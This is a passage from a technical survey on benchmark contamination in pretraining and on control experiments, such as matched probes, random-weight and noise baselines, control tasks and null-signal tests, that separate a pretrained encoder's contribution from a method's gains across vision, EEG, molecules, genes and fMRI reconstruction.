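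Schaeffer and colleagues model this by writing the average loss at token t, a measure of how improbable the correct token is, as

loss(t) ≈ E + A·t^(−α)

If E is clearly above zero, each additional token adds a fixed risk of error, so the chance of finishing a solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the risk per token falls so quickly that the total risk stays finite, and the model can recite a solution of any length. Raising the temperature lowers the effective α, which can remove this ability. At temperature 1, accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40 in highly contaminated models, compared with about 2 in models trained with few copies.

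### The contamination paradox

Multiple-choice tests react to much lighter exposure. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mixed questions from seven such benchmarks into web text between 4 and 144 times and kept 10,000 questions out. These are the accuracies, in percent, for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount known as "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model that popularized it:

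| Parameters | Questions kept out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised multiple-choice scores by 6 to 16 points, while ten copies did almost nothing for written solutions to MATH. This is probably because a multiple-choice answer counts as correct if the model assigns it even a slightly higher probability than the alternatives.

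Yet the same paper is the main source for the view that leakage hardly matters. Bordt and colleagues found that 12 copies raised the smallest model's score by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but had no measurable effect when it trained on fifteen times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, all the copies came early, and even 144 copies made no difference after the model had trained on fresh text for five more Chinchilla amounts. Many recent language models train far beyond the Chinchilla amount, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that individual test questions quite likely don't matter for them.

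Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, ask how leakage can be both potent and negligible. They answer that memorization depends on a model's capacity, meaning its number of parameters, and on its incentive, meaning how much memorizing the test set would lower its training loss. The incentive depends on the dose:

dose = copies × tokens in the benchmark / tokens in the whole corpus

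The explanation can be put in four steps:

1. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus, so memorizing a benchmark pays off in proportion to its dose.
2. A model with more parameters has more room to store text that makes up only a small part of the corpus. At a fixed dose, the effect therefore grows with model size.
3. Adding fresh text while the number of copies stays the same lowers the dose, and the effect shrinks. This is what happened in the heavily trained models.
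4. When model and corpus grow together, the two changes pull in opposite directions, which may be why Bordt and colleagues found no steady trend across their Chinchilla-optimal models.

For example, ten copies of MATH make up 0.2% of the data for the 344-million-parameter model above, but about one millionth of a 15-trillion-token corpus, the size reported for Llama 3.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, provide good evidence for steps 2 and 3. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, adding test questions and other texts to the corpus of only one model in each pair. For the same number of copies of a text, memorization was weaker when the corpus was larger and stronger when the model was larger.

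The effect of exposure depends on timing as well as dose. In the Hubble experiments, texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no trace in the final model, while texts from the last quarter left a stronger trace than texts spread over the whole run. Magar and Schwartz, however, found that exploitation was highest after early exposure, so the effect of timing probably depends on the training schedule and any later fine-tuning. Forgetting also depends on fresh data. When Bordt and colleagues continued training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before it was complete.

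Whether the effect is negligible also depends on the number of copies. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on seven times the Chinchilla amount of data. Four copies raised the score by about 1 point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19. This suggests that a few copies in a very large corpus probably add a point or two at most on a multiple-choice test, but a benchmark that occurs a hundred times could still be a serious problem.

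### Duplicates in content

All these experiments inserted exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with a public corpus. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate there, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition tasks. None of the standard decontamination methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

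In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which requires reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose from 66.0% to as much as 87.9% on the half whose problems had no duplicates in training. This gain of up to nearly 22 points was about as large as the gain on the duplicated half. Fine-tuning on texts that were merely close to MuSR problems in an embedding space barely changed the score.

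The 22 points come from fine-tuning on nothing but duplicates. For a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates each of 125 problems. After ten passes, accuracy on the other 125 problems was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning in all three models, though part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the clean model got worse. The test is still only partly realistic. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, so the rate comes from a different benchmark. They also added the duplicates during fine-tuning, which comes much later than pretraining and uses far less data.

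Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains "shallow generalization" because they reach new items of the same benchmark but mostly not similar benchmarks. The evidence that they mostly don't reach similar benchmarks is thin. Olmo 3's score on the comparison test for MuSR did not improve, but it was close to chance, so the test might not have detected an improvement. Duplicates of MBPP raised the score on a second programming test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. On a third benchmark, ZebraLogic, which consists of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates raised the score only a little or lowered it. Some of the gain on MuSR probably came from learning how to work through this type of problem, since a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the training solutions and better solutions led to larger gains.

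These results seem to contradict those for MATH, where a change of wording wiped out the gain. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) shows that the effect of rewording depends on what the model has to remember. Singh built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values for one setting and no clue to the right one, so an uninformed model scores 25%. Singh then fine-tuned pairs of models, gave each member of a pair the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the two on every task. Models scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher than their partners on the tasks whose answers they had been given. Rewording the tasks barely changed this advantage, and after restructuring it was 2.8 to 5.6 points. A link between a task and one value is much easier to carry over to a new wording than a memorized page of algebra. The sizes of these gains are a poor guide to real benchmarks, because Singh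 repeated each answer 64 times and then scaled down the effect of the fine-tuning before testing.

### When removing the overlap changes nothing

Researchers who find overlap usually delete the affected test items and recompute the score. The score often barely changes, as with the near-duplicates in CLIP's data.

Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) report in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* that 460 of the 1,600 test images in a widely used collection of brain scans had a near-copy in its training set. This is train-test leakage rather than pretraining exposure, but the repair, removing the affected test images, is the same. They trained nine kinds of network to recognize tumours and scored each with and without the 460 images. Removing the images changed balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, by only 0.009 on average, and the weakest networks scored higher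 without them.

The networks could have had the same kinds of help on the "clean" test images as on the deleted ones, so we can't conclude that the benchmark is sound. Among the test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from patients who also had images in the training set. A simple classifier given only file properties, such as size and compression settings, could tell tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The networks did not receive these properties, but the pixels may contain other traces of where an image came from.

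Deleting exposed items from a test compares them with the remaining items. This comparison can differ from the effect of exposure, which is the difference between the score on an item and what the score on that same item would have been without exposure.

Sometimes, as with CLIP, there are simply too few exposed items to move the average, however much the encoder has memorized.

The test items left after deleting contaminated ones may also have benefited from the exposure. After fine-tuning on exact copies of half of MuSR, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on the copied half and 87.3% on the other half. Deleting the copied half would lower the overall score by 0.3 points, from 87.6% to 87.3%, although the contamination had raised it by more than 21 points.

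Exposed questions may also have been harder to begin with. Suppose that a model scores 80% on 70 clean questions and would score 20% on 30 hard ones, but exposure raises its score on the hard ones to 80%. Removing the exposed questions leaves the score at 80%, but without exposure the score on the full test would have been 62%. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, simulated this problem with the paired Hubble models, where the clean twin shows what the score should have been. They drew test sets of 500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 30% of the questions exposed. When the exposed questions were hard and heavily repeated, the uncorrected score had a typical error of 29.2 points. Giving less weight to questions that looked memorized only reduced the error to 22.3. When exposure was unrelated to difficulty,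 the same correction cut the error from 13.1 to 6.4.

Wei and colleagues reduced the error in most settings by also using a second model to help estimate how the contaminated model would have answered the exposed questions without exposure. The error fell to 1.8 points for heavy random exposure but stayed above 10 for hard questions. The method also requires developers to insert some test items into the training data at random and record which ones ("spiking"), which a researcher who downloads a finished encoder can't do.

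### From language models to frozen encoders

None of these experiments used a probe on a frozen encoder, so their numbers do not apply directly. The findings on temperature and solution length do not apply at all, because an encoder turns an input into one vector and does not generate an answer. The large effects of exact copies are also a poor guide, because those copies included the answers, and an encoder trained on images alone has no answers to store. CLIP is an intermediate case, since a caption may or may not name the class.

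Freezing also removes a source of forgetting. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, the test solutions became more predictable for models that had seen few copies of the test set and less predictable for those that had seen many, apparently because the new training overwrote memorized solutions. A frozen encoder keeps any changes that exposure made to its features, so the null results from Strodthoff and colleagues and from Dubey may not apply to it.

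The roles of capacity and dose probably carry over if researchers count encounters and not just copies. Magar and Schwartz point out that training on a corpus 50 times turns one copy into 50 encounters. Large language models often train on most of their data only once or a few times, but CLIP trained on its 400 million pairs 32 times. A photograph that occurs once in that dataset therefore had 32 chances to affect the features, and CLIP's training included less of the fresh data that made the language models forget.

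The distinction between memorizing and exploiting also matters for encoders. The features may contain traces of a test photograph, but a simple probe may be unable to use those traces to name the animal. Finding them therefore does not show that the score is too high.

Semantic duplicates are the closest parallel to structure overlap, since in both cases scores also rise on test items that the model was never trained on. The reassuring results about dilution are least useful for semantic duplicates. A fixed number of copies of a test photograph becomes a smaller share of the data as the corpus grows, but a larger collection of web images also contains more photographs of a common class, such as zebras, so that class's share can stay the same.

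## Running the baselines that separate encoder from method

Researchers who download a finished encoder cannot choose how many copies of the test set went into its training, but they can keep the test fixed and replace the method, the probe, the encoder's weights or its features one at a time. These controls need little compute because most of them reuse features already computed, and it makes sense to run the simplest ones first.

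### Averaging the features of each class

The encoder-only baseline comes first, since there is no method gain to discuss without it. A common choice is nearest class mean, the nearest-average classifier from the animal experiment. Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, define it in two lines. Let h(x) be the frozen feature vector of an input x, and C_k the set of training examples of class k. Then

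μ_k = (1/|C_k|) × Σ h(x), summed over all x in C_k

predicted class = the k with the smallest distance ‖h(x) − μ_k‖

Suppose an encoder produces only two features per photograph. Three zebra photographs have the features (4, 1), (5, 1) and (6, 4), so their average is (5, 2). Three otter photographs have (1, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 5), so their average is (2, 5). A new photograph has the features (4, 3). Its squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2 from the zebra average and 4 + 4 = 8 from the otter average, so the classifier labels it a zebra. Adding a horse class with an average of (6, 6) leaves the other two averages unchanged. The photograph's squared distance from the horse average is 4 + 9 = 13, so the classifier still labels it a zebra.

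### Learning classes in batches

This last property makes nearest class mean a strong baseline for class-incremental learning. There, a system learns classes in batches, called tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier batches. At test time it must choose among all the classes it has learned so far, without being told which batch an item belongs to. Networks trained this way tend to forget old classes, because training on new ones changes the weights that the old ones depended on. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have developed many methods to prevent it, and recent ones often start from a pretrained encoder.

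Janson and colleagues compared such methods on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten batches of ten classes. Every system started from the same encoder, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. After the last batch, nearest class mean reached 83.70% accuracy. L2P, a method that learns small prompts to steer the frozen encoder, reached 83.83%, and two older methods reached 60.69% and 47.01%. Of six methods that could also store 50 old images per class, only two beat nearest class mean, and the better of them reached 86.31%.

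The same comparison includes another simple classifier on the same frozen encoder, a single layer trained on one batch after another. It forgot most of the old classes and ended at 17.72% accuracy. L2P's method gain is 66 points over this baseline but only 0.1 points over the other encoder-only baseline. Researchers should try several simple classifiers and subtract the best score, because a weak baseline inflates the method's measured gain.

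Nearest class mean did worse on the more varied images in Split ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as cartoons, graffiti and origami. It scored 55.56%, compared with 61.57% for L2P. Janson and colleagues suggest that pretraining may already have captured most of what these benchmarks test, and they ask for benchmarks that differ more from the pretraining data. They may be right, but the nearest class mean results cannot show it, because the same pattern would appear whether the encoder had trained on the CIFAR-100 classes or was just better at photographs than at origami.

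*CLIP Model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (Thengane, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tests a baseline that uses no training images from the benchmark tasks. This baseline, Continual-CLIP, is the frozen CLIP model with zero-shot classification. On CIFAR-100 split into ten batches of classes, its final accuracy was 66.72%, compared with 65.22% for the best specialised method in the paper's table. With 50 batches of two classes, the specialised methods dropped to 59.76% or less, while CLIP stayed at 66.72% because it was not trained on the batches and so had nothing to forget.

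This comparison is less informative about the methods, because they did not start from CLIP. One of them, BiC, ended at 53.54% here but at 81.42% in Janson and colleagues' experiments, where it had a pretrained encoder. The set-ups also differ in other ways, but pretraining is probably the main reason for the gap. Continual-CLIP shows that a pretrained model can do well on a continual-learning benchmark without learning anything during the test.

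Later results have mostly supported nearest class mean as a baseline. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) compares it with the DSDM method on a small frozen encoder, ResNet-18. Nearest class mean did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and much better on CORe50, a set of household objects filmed in different surroundings, but worse on CIFAR-100.

For text, Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, survey experiments with the language model BART. One dataset, CLINC, has 150 kinds of user request in ten batches. Nearest class mean scored 83.6% on it, and the best method that trained on each batch in turn scored 76.4%. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a statistical method from long before neural encoders, reached 93.7% on the same frozen features. LDA also uses Σ, a matrix that describes how the features vary together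 within a class, and picks the class with the highest score

score_k(x) = h(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_k − ½ μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_k

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) gives the same answers as nearest class mean if its covariance matrix Σ is the identity matrix. A version of LDA that first maps the features into a higher-dimensional space reached 96.6%, slightly more than the 95.3% from fine-tuning BART on all the classes at once.

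Nearest class mean can greatly understate what an encoder's features contain. On a set of banking questions, it scored 71.1%, while LDA scored 89.1%. A new method that beat nearest class mean by ten points there would still be eight points behind LDA, a textbook method. The 4-point gain in the animal experiment might also disappear in a comparison with LDA.

Momeni and Liu conclude that continual learning usually doesn't need to learn new features, because a good frozen encoder already has them. Janson and colleagues want methods that go well beyond the knowledge in the pretrained model. These positions are compatible because they concern different goals. Someone who only needs a working system has no reason to prefer a complicated method to LDA. But a benchmark on which LDA matches full training is a poor test of whether a method can learn new features.

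The image experiments in this survey use DINOv2 because it learns without labels, which was meant to prevent "information leakage" from classes the encoder had already learned. This removes only the exposure to labels. DINOv2's training images probably still included many of the test classes.

### Giving both sides the same probe

Some methods change the encoder's features instead of the classifier. To measure their effect, a researcher trains one probe on the original features and another on the changed ones, and compares the scores. Both probes must start from the same pretrained weights, read the same layer, and use the same kind of classifier, trained with the same effort. A recent case from seizure detection shows how misleading the comparison can be when the probes do not match.

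Dani and Liebe (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation for EEG-FM under Fixed Computational Budgets*, proposed a low-compute way to adapt an EEG encoder to a new clinical dataset. They continued the encoder's self-supervised training on unlabelled recordings from that dataset, updating only 9% of the parameters, then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe to detect seizures. They tested this on two pretrained encoders, BIOT and CBraMod, and the largest gains were on CHB-MIT, the seizure dataset from the audit of EEG models above.

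In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) reran the released code and wrote their own version of it. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, in percent. Each is the probability that the probe rates a random seizure segment higher than a random segment without a seizure, so 50 is chance.

| | BIOT, original | BIOT, adapted | CBraMod, original | CBraMod, adapted |
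|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 46.9 | 83.1 | 54.1 | 83.7 |
| Matched probes | 55.0 | 54.4 | 92.0 | 92.0 |

The published gains were 36.2 points for BIOT and 29.5 for CBraMod. With matched probes, the gains were −0.6 (95% interval −3.8 to +2.6) for BIOT and +0.01 (−0.02 to +0.04) for CBraMod.

The most important difference was in the starting weights. In the released code, the probe without adaptation used the pretrained weights, but the adaptation step loaded them only if the user supplied a setting that appears in none of the configuration files. By default, the code therefore adapted the last block of a randomly initialised encoder and then overwrote the pretrained encoder with the result. This nearly random encoder did better than the pretrained one.

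On a test set of only two patients, a probe on BIOT with random weights scored 97.0 and 86.1, while a probe on the pretrained BIOT scored 41.2 and 64.0. The choice of test patients largely explains this strange result. When Johny and Sankoorikal repeated the comparison with five different groups of test patients, the random weights were ahead by 2 points on average, with an interval from 13 points behind to 17 ahead. At least 14 papers have used the same two-patient test set.

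The released code also trained the CBraMod probe on the wrong output. It used the output of the last layer, which turns the features back into a brain signal during pretraining, instead of the features. The code left on dropout too, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Even when it started from the pretrained weights, adaptation gained 8.7 points with this probe. Reading the correct layer alone reduced the gain to 0.4, turning dropout off alone reduced it to 2.1, and doing both reduced it to 0.01. The poor probe had hidden most of the frozen encoder's ability. With a good probe, the encoder scored 92.0 without adaptation, well above the published score with adaptation.

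Johny and Sankoorikal could not verify which settings produced the published numbers, and none of the settings they tried reproduced all four. But the random start reproduced the size of the BIOT gain, at 36.0 points, so it is the most likely explanation. They had no access to the other two datasets that Dani and Liebe used, so the gains on those remain untested.

Pretraining contamination probably did not contribute to the 36-point gain, since the name of the BIOT weights file lists two other collections of recordings and not CHB-MIT. A faulty comparison can produce a gain that large even when the encoder was not pretrained on the evaluation data, so it is worth checking the probes before blaming the pretraining data.

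### Equal training for the probes

Using the same training recipe on both sides may still not be fair. On Siena, a second seizure dataset with 14 patients, adaptation improved BIOT by 9.2 points when Johny and Sankoorikal trained every probe for ten passes through the data. They then searched the same 30 combinations of settings for each side, with up to 500 passes, and chose the best using separate validation data. The gain fell to 1.7 points, mainly because the unadapted encoder's score rose from 51.3 to 73.6. The gains from two heavier adaptation recipes fell from about 21 points to 2.4 and 3.1.

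The likely reason is that some features are easier to train on than others. Random BIOT features, for example, were 3.5 to 11 times as large as the pretrained ones, so a learning rate that suits one set may be far too low for the other. Johny and Sankoorikal recommend running the same search on both sides, with raw features and with features rescaled to a common size. Absolute scores also matter. The 9.2-point gain on Siena was between two poor classifiers, one of them barely above chance.

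These results do not show that the adaptation is useless. Across 18 comparisons with tuned probes, its effect ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points. In 12 of them, the data ruled out an effect larger than 3 points in either direction. Johny and Sankoorikal chose the 3-point margin themselves, and only six comparisons would pass with a 2-point margin. They also planned many of the checks after seeing earlier results.

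Matched probes measure what the adaptation adds to this encoder. The encoder's own 92.0 could come from a good general model of brain signals or from earlier training on similar seizures, and the probes can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Taking the pretraining away

To see how much of a score depends on pretraining, a researcher can keep the encoder's architecture and randomize its weights. This is a fair test because a random network still passes on much of the information in its input, and a probe can often use it.

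Shahi, Aristimunha and Delorme (2026), in *EEGDash Corpus*, used this control while checking whether public data are enough to pretrain an EEG encoder. They assembled 14,075 hours of freely available recordings and used them to train REVE-Base, an existing encoder, twice from scratch. The released version had trained on 61,415 hours, most of them from clinical archives that do not allow redistribution. They then trained linear probes on seven tasks. Their measure is balanced accuracy (BA), adjusted for the number of classes K:

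adjusted score = (BA − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Untrained | Retrained | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement (PhysioNet-MI) | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 |
| Imagined movement (BCIC-IV-2a) | 0.150 | 0.230 | 0.191 |
| Imagined speech | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.088 |
| Emotion | 0.162 | 0.159 | 0.167 |
| Clinical recordings at rest | 0.568 | 0.694 | 0.681 |
| Mental arithmetic | 0.111 | 0.340 | 0.295 |
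| Seizures (CHB-MIT) | 0.029 | 0.423 | 0.529 |
| Average | 0.200 | 0.331 | 0.333 |

On average, the retrained encoder matches the released one and the untrained encoder reaches 60% of their score, but the results vary widely between tasks. For emotion, random weights do as well as trained ones, so exposure is unlikely to have raised that score much unless the rest of the pretraining lowered it by a similar amount. For seizures, almost the whole score comes from pretraining, so a researcher who wants to call seizures "unseen" has to audit the pretraining data.

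In this case, much of the audit has already been done. Shahi and colleagues excluded the source datasets of the seven tasks from their public collection, so the retrained encoder's training data should have no items in common with them. But the collection covers the same kinds of task and includes one other seizure dataset, Siena. The seizure scores also varied widely between runs of a single encoder, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 or more, and the gap between the retrained and released versions is only half that.

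Untrained REVE-Base was close to chance on CHB-MIT, while untrained BIOT did extremely well on two patients from the same dataset. The results of this control therefore depend on the network's design and on the test cases, and researchers should repeat it with several random networks and several test sets.

### Features designed by hand

Expert-designed features are usually harder to beat than an untrained network, and pretraining data cannot have contaminated them. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA*, the molecular study from the first section, compares frozen pretrained features with both baselines on ogbg-molhiv, where the task is to predict which of about 41,000 molecules inhibit HIV. With a random forest as the classifier in each case, the area under the ROC curve was 0.665 for the untrained encoder, 0.788 for the pretrained encoder and 0.807 for the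 Morgan fingerprint, the expert-designed baseline.

The fingerprint had an advantage unrelated to quality because it has 2,048 features and the encoder has only 128. At each branch, a random forest considers a number of features equal to the square root of the total, about 45 for the fingerprint and 11 for the encoder. When Kulczykowski and Łabędzki, who ran the study, cut the fingerprint to 128 features, it scored 0.759 on the test molecules, below the encoder's 0.788. On the validation molecules, the fingerprint stayed ahead, 0.799 to 0.782.

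Even when an encoder scores lower than hand-made features, it may contain information they lack. Adding the 32 most informative dimensions of the pretrained features to a 1,024-bit fingerprint raised the test score from 0.803 to 0.830. Adding 32 dimensions from the untrained encoder instead gave 0.800. The gain is uncertain (95% interval 0.003 to 0.054) because only 130 of the test molecules are active.

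The choice of classifier matters for hand-made features too. On a second task, finding antibiotics, a linear classifier scored 0.159 on a precision–recall measure with the pretrained features and 0.112 with 217 standard chemical descriptors. A random forest using the same descriptors scored 0.339, about three times their linear score. A comparison that used only linear classifiers would have put the encoder ahead by understating how well the descriptors can perform.

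Neither comparison separates the effect of seeing similar molecules in pretraining from the encoder's general quality. The roughly 2.9 million pretraining molecules contain 44.7% of the scaffolds (core ring structures) in the HIV test set, so part of the 0.123 gain over random weights may come from pretraining on molecules that share those scaffolds. Measuring that part would require an encoder pretrained without them, similar to an image encoder trained on only the 611 ImageNet classes that do not resemble the test classes.

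### Noise in place of the features

The controls so far mostly prevent the method from taking credit for the encoder. The opposite error is just as easy to make when a system contains a famous pretrained encoder, since readers tend to assume that the encoder does the work. To test this, the researcher keeps the method and replaces the encoder's features with random numbers:

encoder's contribution = S(encoder, method) − S(noise, method)

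This is a more drastic change than using an untrained encoder, because random numbers carry no information about the input's content. It also differs from the null-signal control, which leaves the encoder alone and puts noise in place of the signal the method is supposed to use.

*SoftGene* (Ross, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) ran this control on a system that describes what a set of genes has in common. The system encodes the genes' proteins with ESM-2, a frozen protein language model. A small trained network combines the encodings into ten vectors, which go into Llama, a frozen language model, as if they were words. Llama also receives a short text about the genes that GPT-4.1 Nano wrote from their names, and produces a description such as "zinc ion transmembrane transport".

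The correct descriptions come from Gene Ontology, a public catalogue that groups gene functions into three domains. The scores below are ROUGE-L scores, which measure from 0 to 1 how much of the correct wording appears in the same order.

| Domain | ESM-2 features | Noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological process | 0.264 | 0.256 | 3% |
| Molecular function | 0.314 | 0.285 | 9% |
| Cellular component | 0.212 | 0.151 | 29% |

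The protein encoder contributes almost nothing for biological processes but much more for cellular components, the parts of the cell where proteins are found. This makes sense because a protein's sequence often contains signals that direct it to its place in the cell. Ross and colleagues would have missed this difference if they had reported only the overall Gene Ontology score, which falls from 0.267 to 0.252.

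They also write that even without the protein features, the system outperforms all the baselines. The average scores on Gene Ontology support this, although the best baseline's scores varied so much between runs that it is unclear which of the two is better. The scores on a second collection, MSigDB, do not support it, because the noise version trailed three baselines on ROUGE-L, where it scored 0.135, and three on METEOR, another measure of word overlap. The full system scored 0.215 on ROUGE-L, so the protein encoder is essential on MSigDB.

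We can't credit the trained network with all the performance that remains when noise replaces the encoder's features, because the system contains two other pretrained models. GPT-4.1 Nano also receives the gene names. Gene Ontology has been public since 2000, so both language models may well have trained on its descriptions, and the noise baseline doesn't remove that exposure.

The kind of noise also matters. If each protein keeps the same random vector throughout the experiment, the vector identifies the protein, and the network can learn which descriptions tend to occur with it. This would help whenever the same genes appear in both the training and test sets. Drawing a new random vector each time removes this information too. Researchers who run the control should report which version they used, and ideally run both.

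Ross and colleagues also tested the full system on a split that kept test genes out of training as far as possible. Its ROUGE-L score on Gene Ontology fell only from 0.267 to 0.251, which they take as evidence that the system learns patterns in protein sequences. Running the noise version on the same split would test this directly, because noise that only identifies a gene is useless when the gene wasn't in the training data.

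### Random labels for the probe

A powerful probe can reach a high score by learning the task itself, with little help from the structure of the features. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure this risk. They studied probes that predict the part of speech of each word, such as noun or verb, from the features of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task with the same words and the same 45 labels. In the control task every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. "Dog" might always be label 12 and "ran" always label 37. No grammar can help with this, so the probe has to memorize the labels word by word. They define

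selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's extra 0.1 points on parts of speech are weak evidence that ELMo stores grammar in a way that a linear probe misses, because the network memorizes well enough that it could have gained them by memorization alone.

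A researcher can make a probe more selective by making it smaller. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the real task stayed almost the same at 97.2%, and selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, the usual remedy for memorization, did not help and left the original network's selectivity at 4.1.

Selectivity can also change which features look better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may make it easier to identify the word, which helps the probe predict both the real labels and the random ones.

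The same idea works outside language if the test items share something that a probe could memorize. In the animal experiment, a researcher could assign a random species to each camera and test the probe on new photographs from the same cameras. A high score would show that the probe can identify the cameras and might be using them to predict the real species.

Low selectivity suggests that the probe may have memorized the real task, but does not prove it. Selectivity also reflects only what the probe learns from its own training data. If ELMo's pretraining data had included the test sentences, its features might make the real task easier while leaving the random labels just as hard to predict, and the contaminated encoder would then have higher selectivity than a clean one.

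## Replacing the method's signal with noise

Matched probes can establish that a gain is real, but the gain may still not come from where the developers think it does. Most methods are meant to draw on a particular signal, such as five labelled photographs, a brain scan or a reward for correct answers. In a null-signal control, the researcher replaces that signal with noise, leaves everything else as it was, and measures again:

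contribution of the signal = S(encoder, method, real signal) − S(encoder, method, noise)

If the result survives, the signal did not produce it.

Suppose the new animal classifier also uses species names, as many methods for CLIP do. For the control, the researcher gives it five photographs of random animals for each species instead of the right ones. If accuracy drops only from 90% to 88%, the correctly labelled photographs account for 2 points, and the paper can't claim that the classifier learns a species from five examples. The control doesn't show whether the other 88% comes from the encoder having trained on zebras, for example, or from it being good at matching names with pictures.

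Researchers can replace the signal with noise at test time, to check whether a finished system uses it, or during training, to check whether the method needs it to learn. Brain decoding provides a well-studied case of noise at test time, and reinforcement learning provides a case of noise during training.

### Pictures reconstructed from brain scans

In these experiments, a person looks at photographs in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. A computer then tries to produce each photograph from the scan alone. The system that Takagi and Nishimoto (2023) extend in *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models* works in three steps:

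1. A linear regression turns the scan into two sets of features. One describes the rough layout of the photograph, and the other consists of the CLIP features of its caption.
2. The layout features yield a blurry first image.
3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures from the web, redraws this image with the caption features as a guide.

Only the regression learns from brain data, using scans of the same person looking at other photographs. CLIP and the generator are pretrained and frozen. Since the generator can produce a realistic picture from almost any input, a realistic result is weak evidence that the scan contributed much.

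In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested this system and a similar one, Brain-Diffuser, on the dataset both had used, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains about 30,000 scans from each of eight people. For the null-signal control, they arranged the Stable Diffusion system's test scans in a table with one row per photograph and one column per voxel, then shuffled each column separately. Every voxel kept its values, but the rows no longer matched any photograph. They fed these rows into the trained regression, generated five images per photograph, and kept the one that looked most like the photograph. Takagi and Nishimoto had selected the example pictures in their first paper the same way. The selected images resembled the photographs convincingly, although the shuffled scans contained no information about them.

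Selection is part of the explanation. Choosing the best of five images requires comparing them with the original photograph, which lets information about the photograph into the result. The control therefore discredits the example pictures more than the accuracy scores, which Takagi and Nishimoto average over all five images. With shuffled scans and no selection, accuracy at identifying which of two photographs an image resembles should be 50%, well below their reported 74.3%. Takagi and Nishimoto chose the examples in their 2023 paper at random, and Brain-Diffuser did not select its examples by similarity.

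### Forty kinds of photograph

Choosing the best of five works only if one of the five is already close to the photograph. This is likely in NSD because its photographs are much less varied than their number suggests. When Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP features of the captions, they found about 40 clusters, most of which a single word could describe, such as "giraffe", "airplane" or "tennis". The training and test photographs largely shared these clusters. For many test photographs, they also found training photographs with nearly the same content and layout.

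The regression makes this worse. If y₁ to y_N are the feature vectors of the training photographs, its prediction for a new scan is always a weighted sum of them:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

The weights m depend on the scan. When the training vectors form a few tight clusters, the predictions tend to stay near those clusters, whatever the scan contains. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, adding new clusters fixed it, but adding more examples from the same clusters did not. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so a dataset would not have to cover every possible kind of picture.

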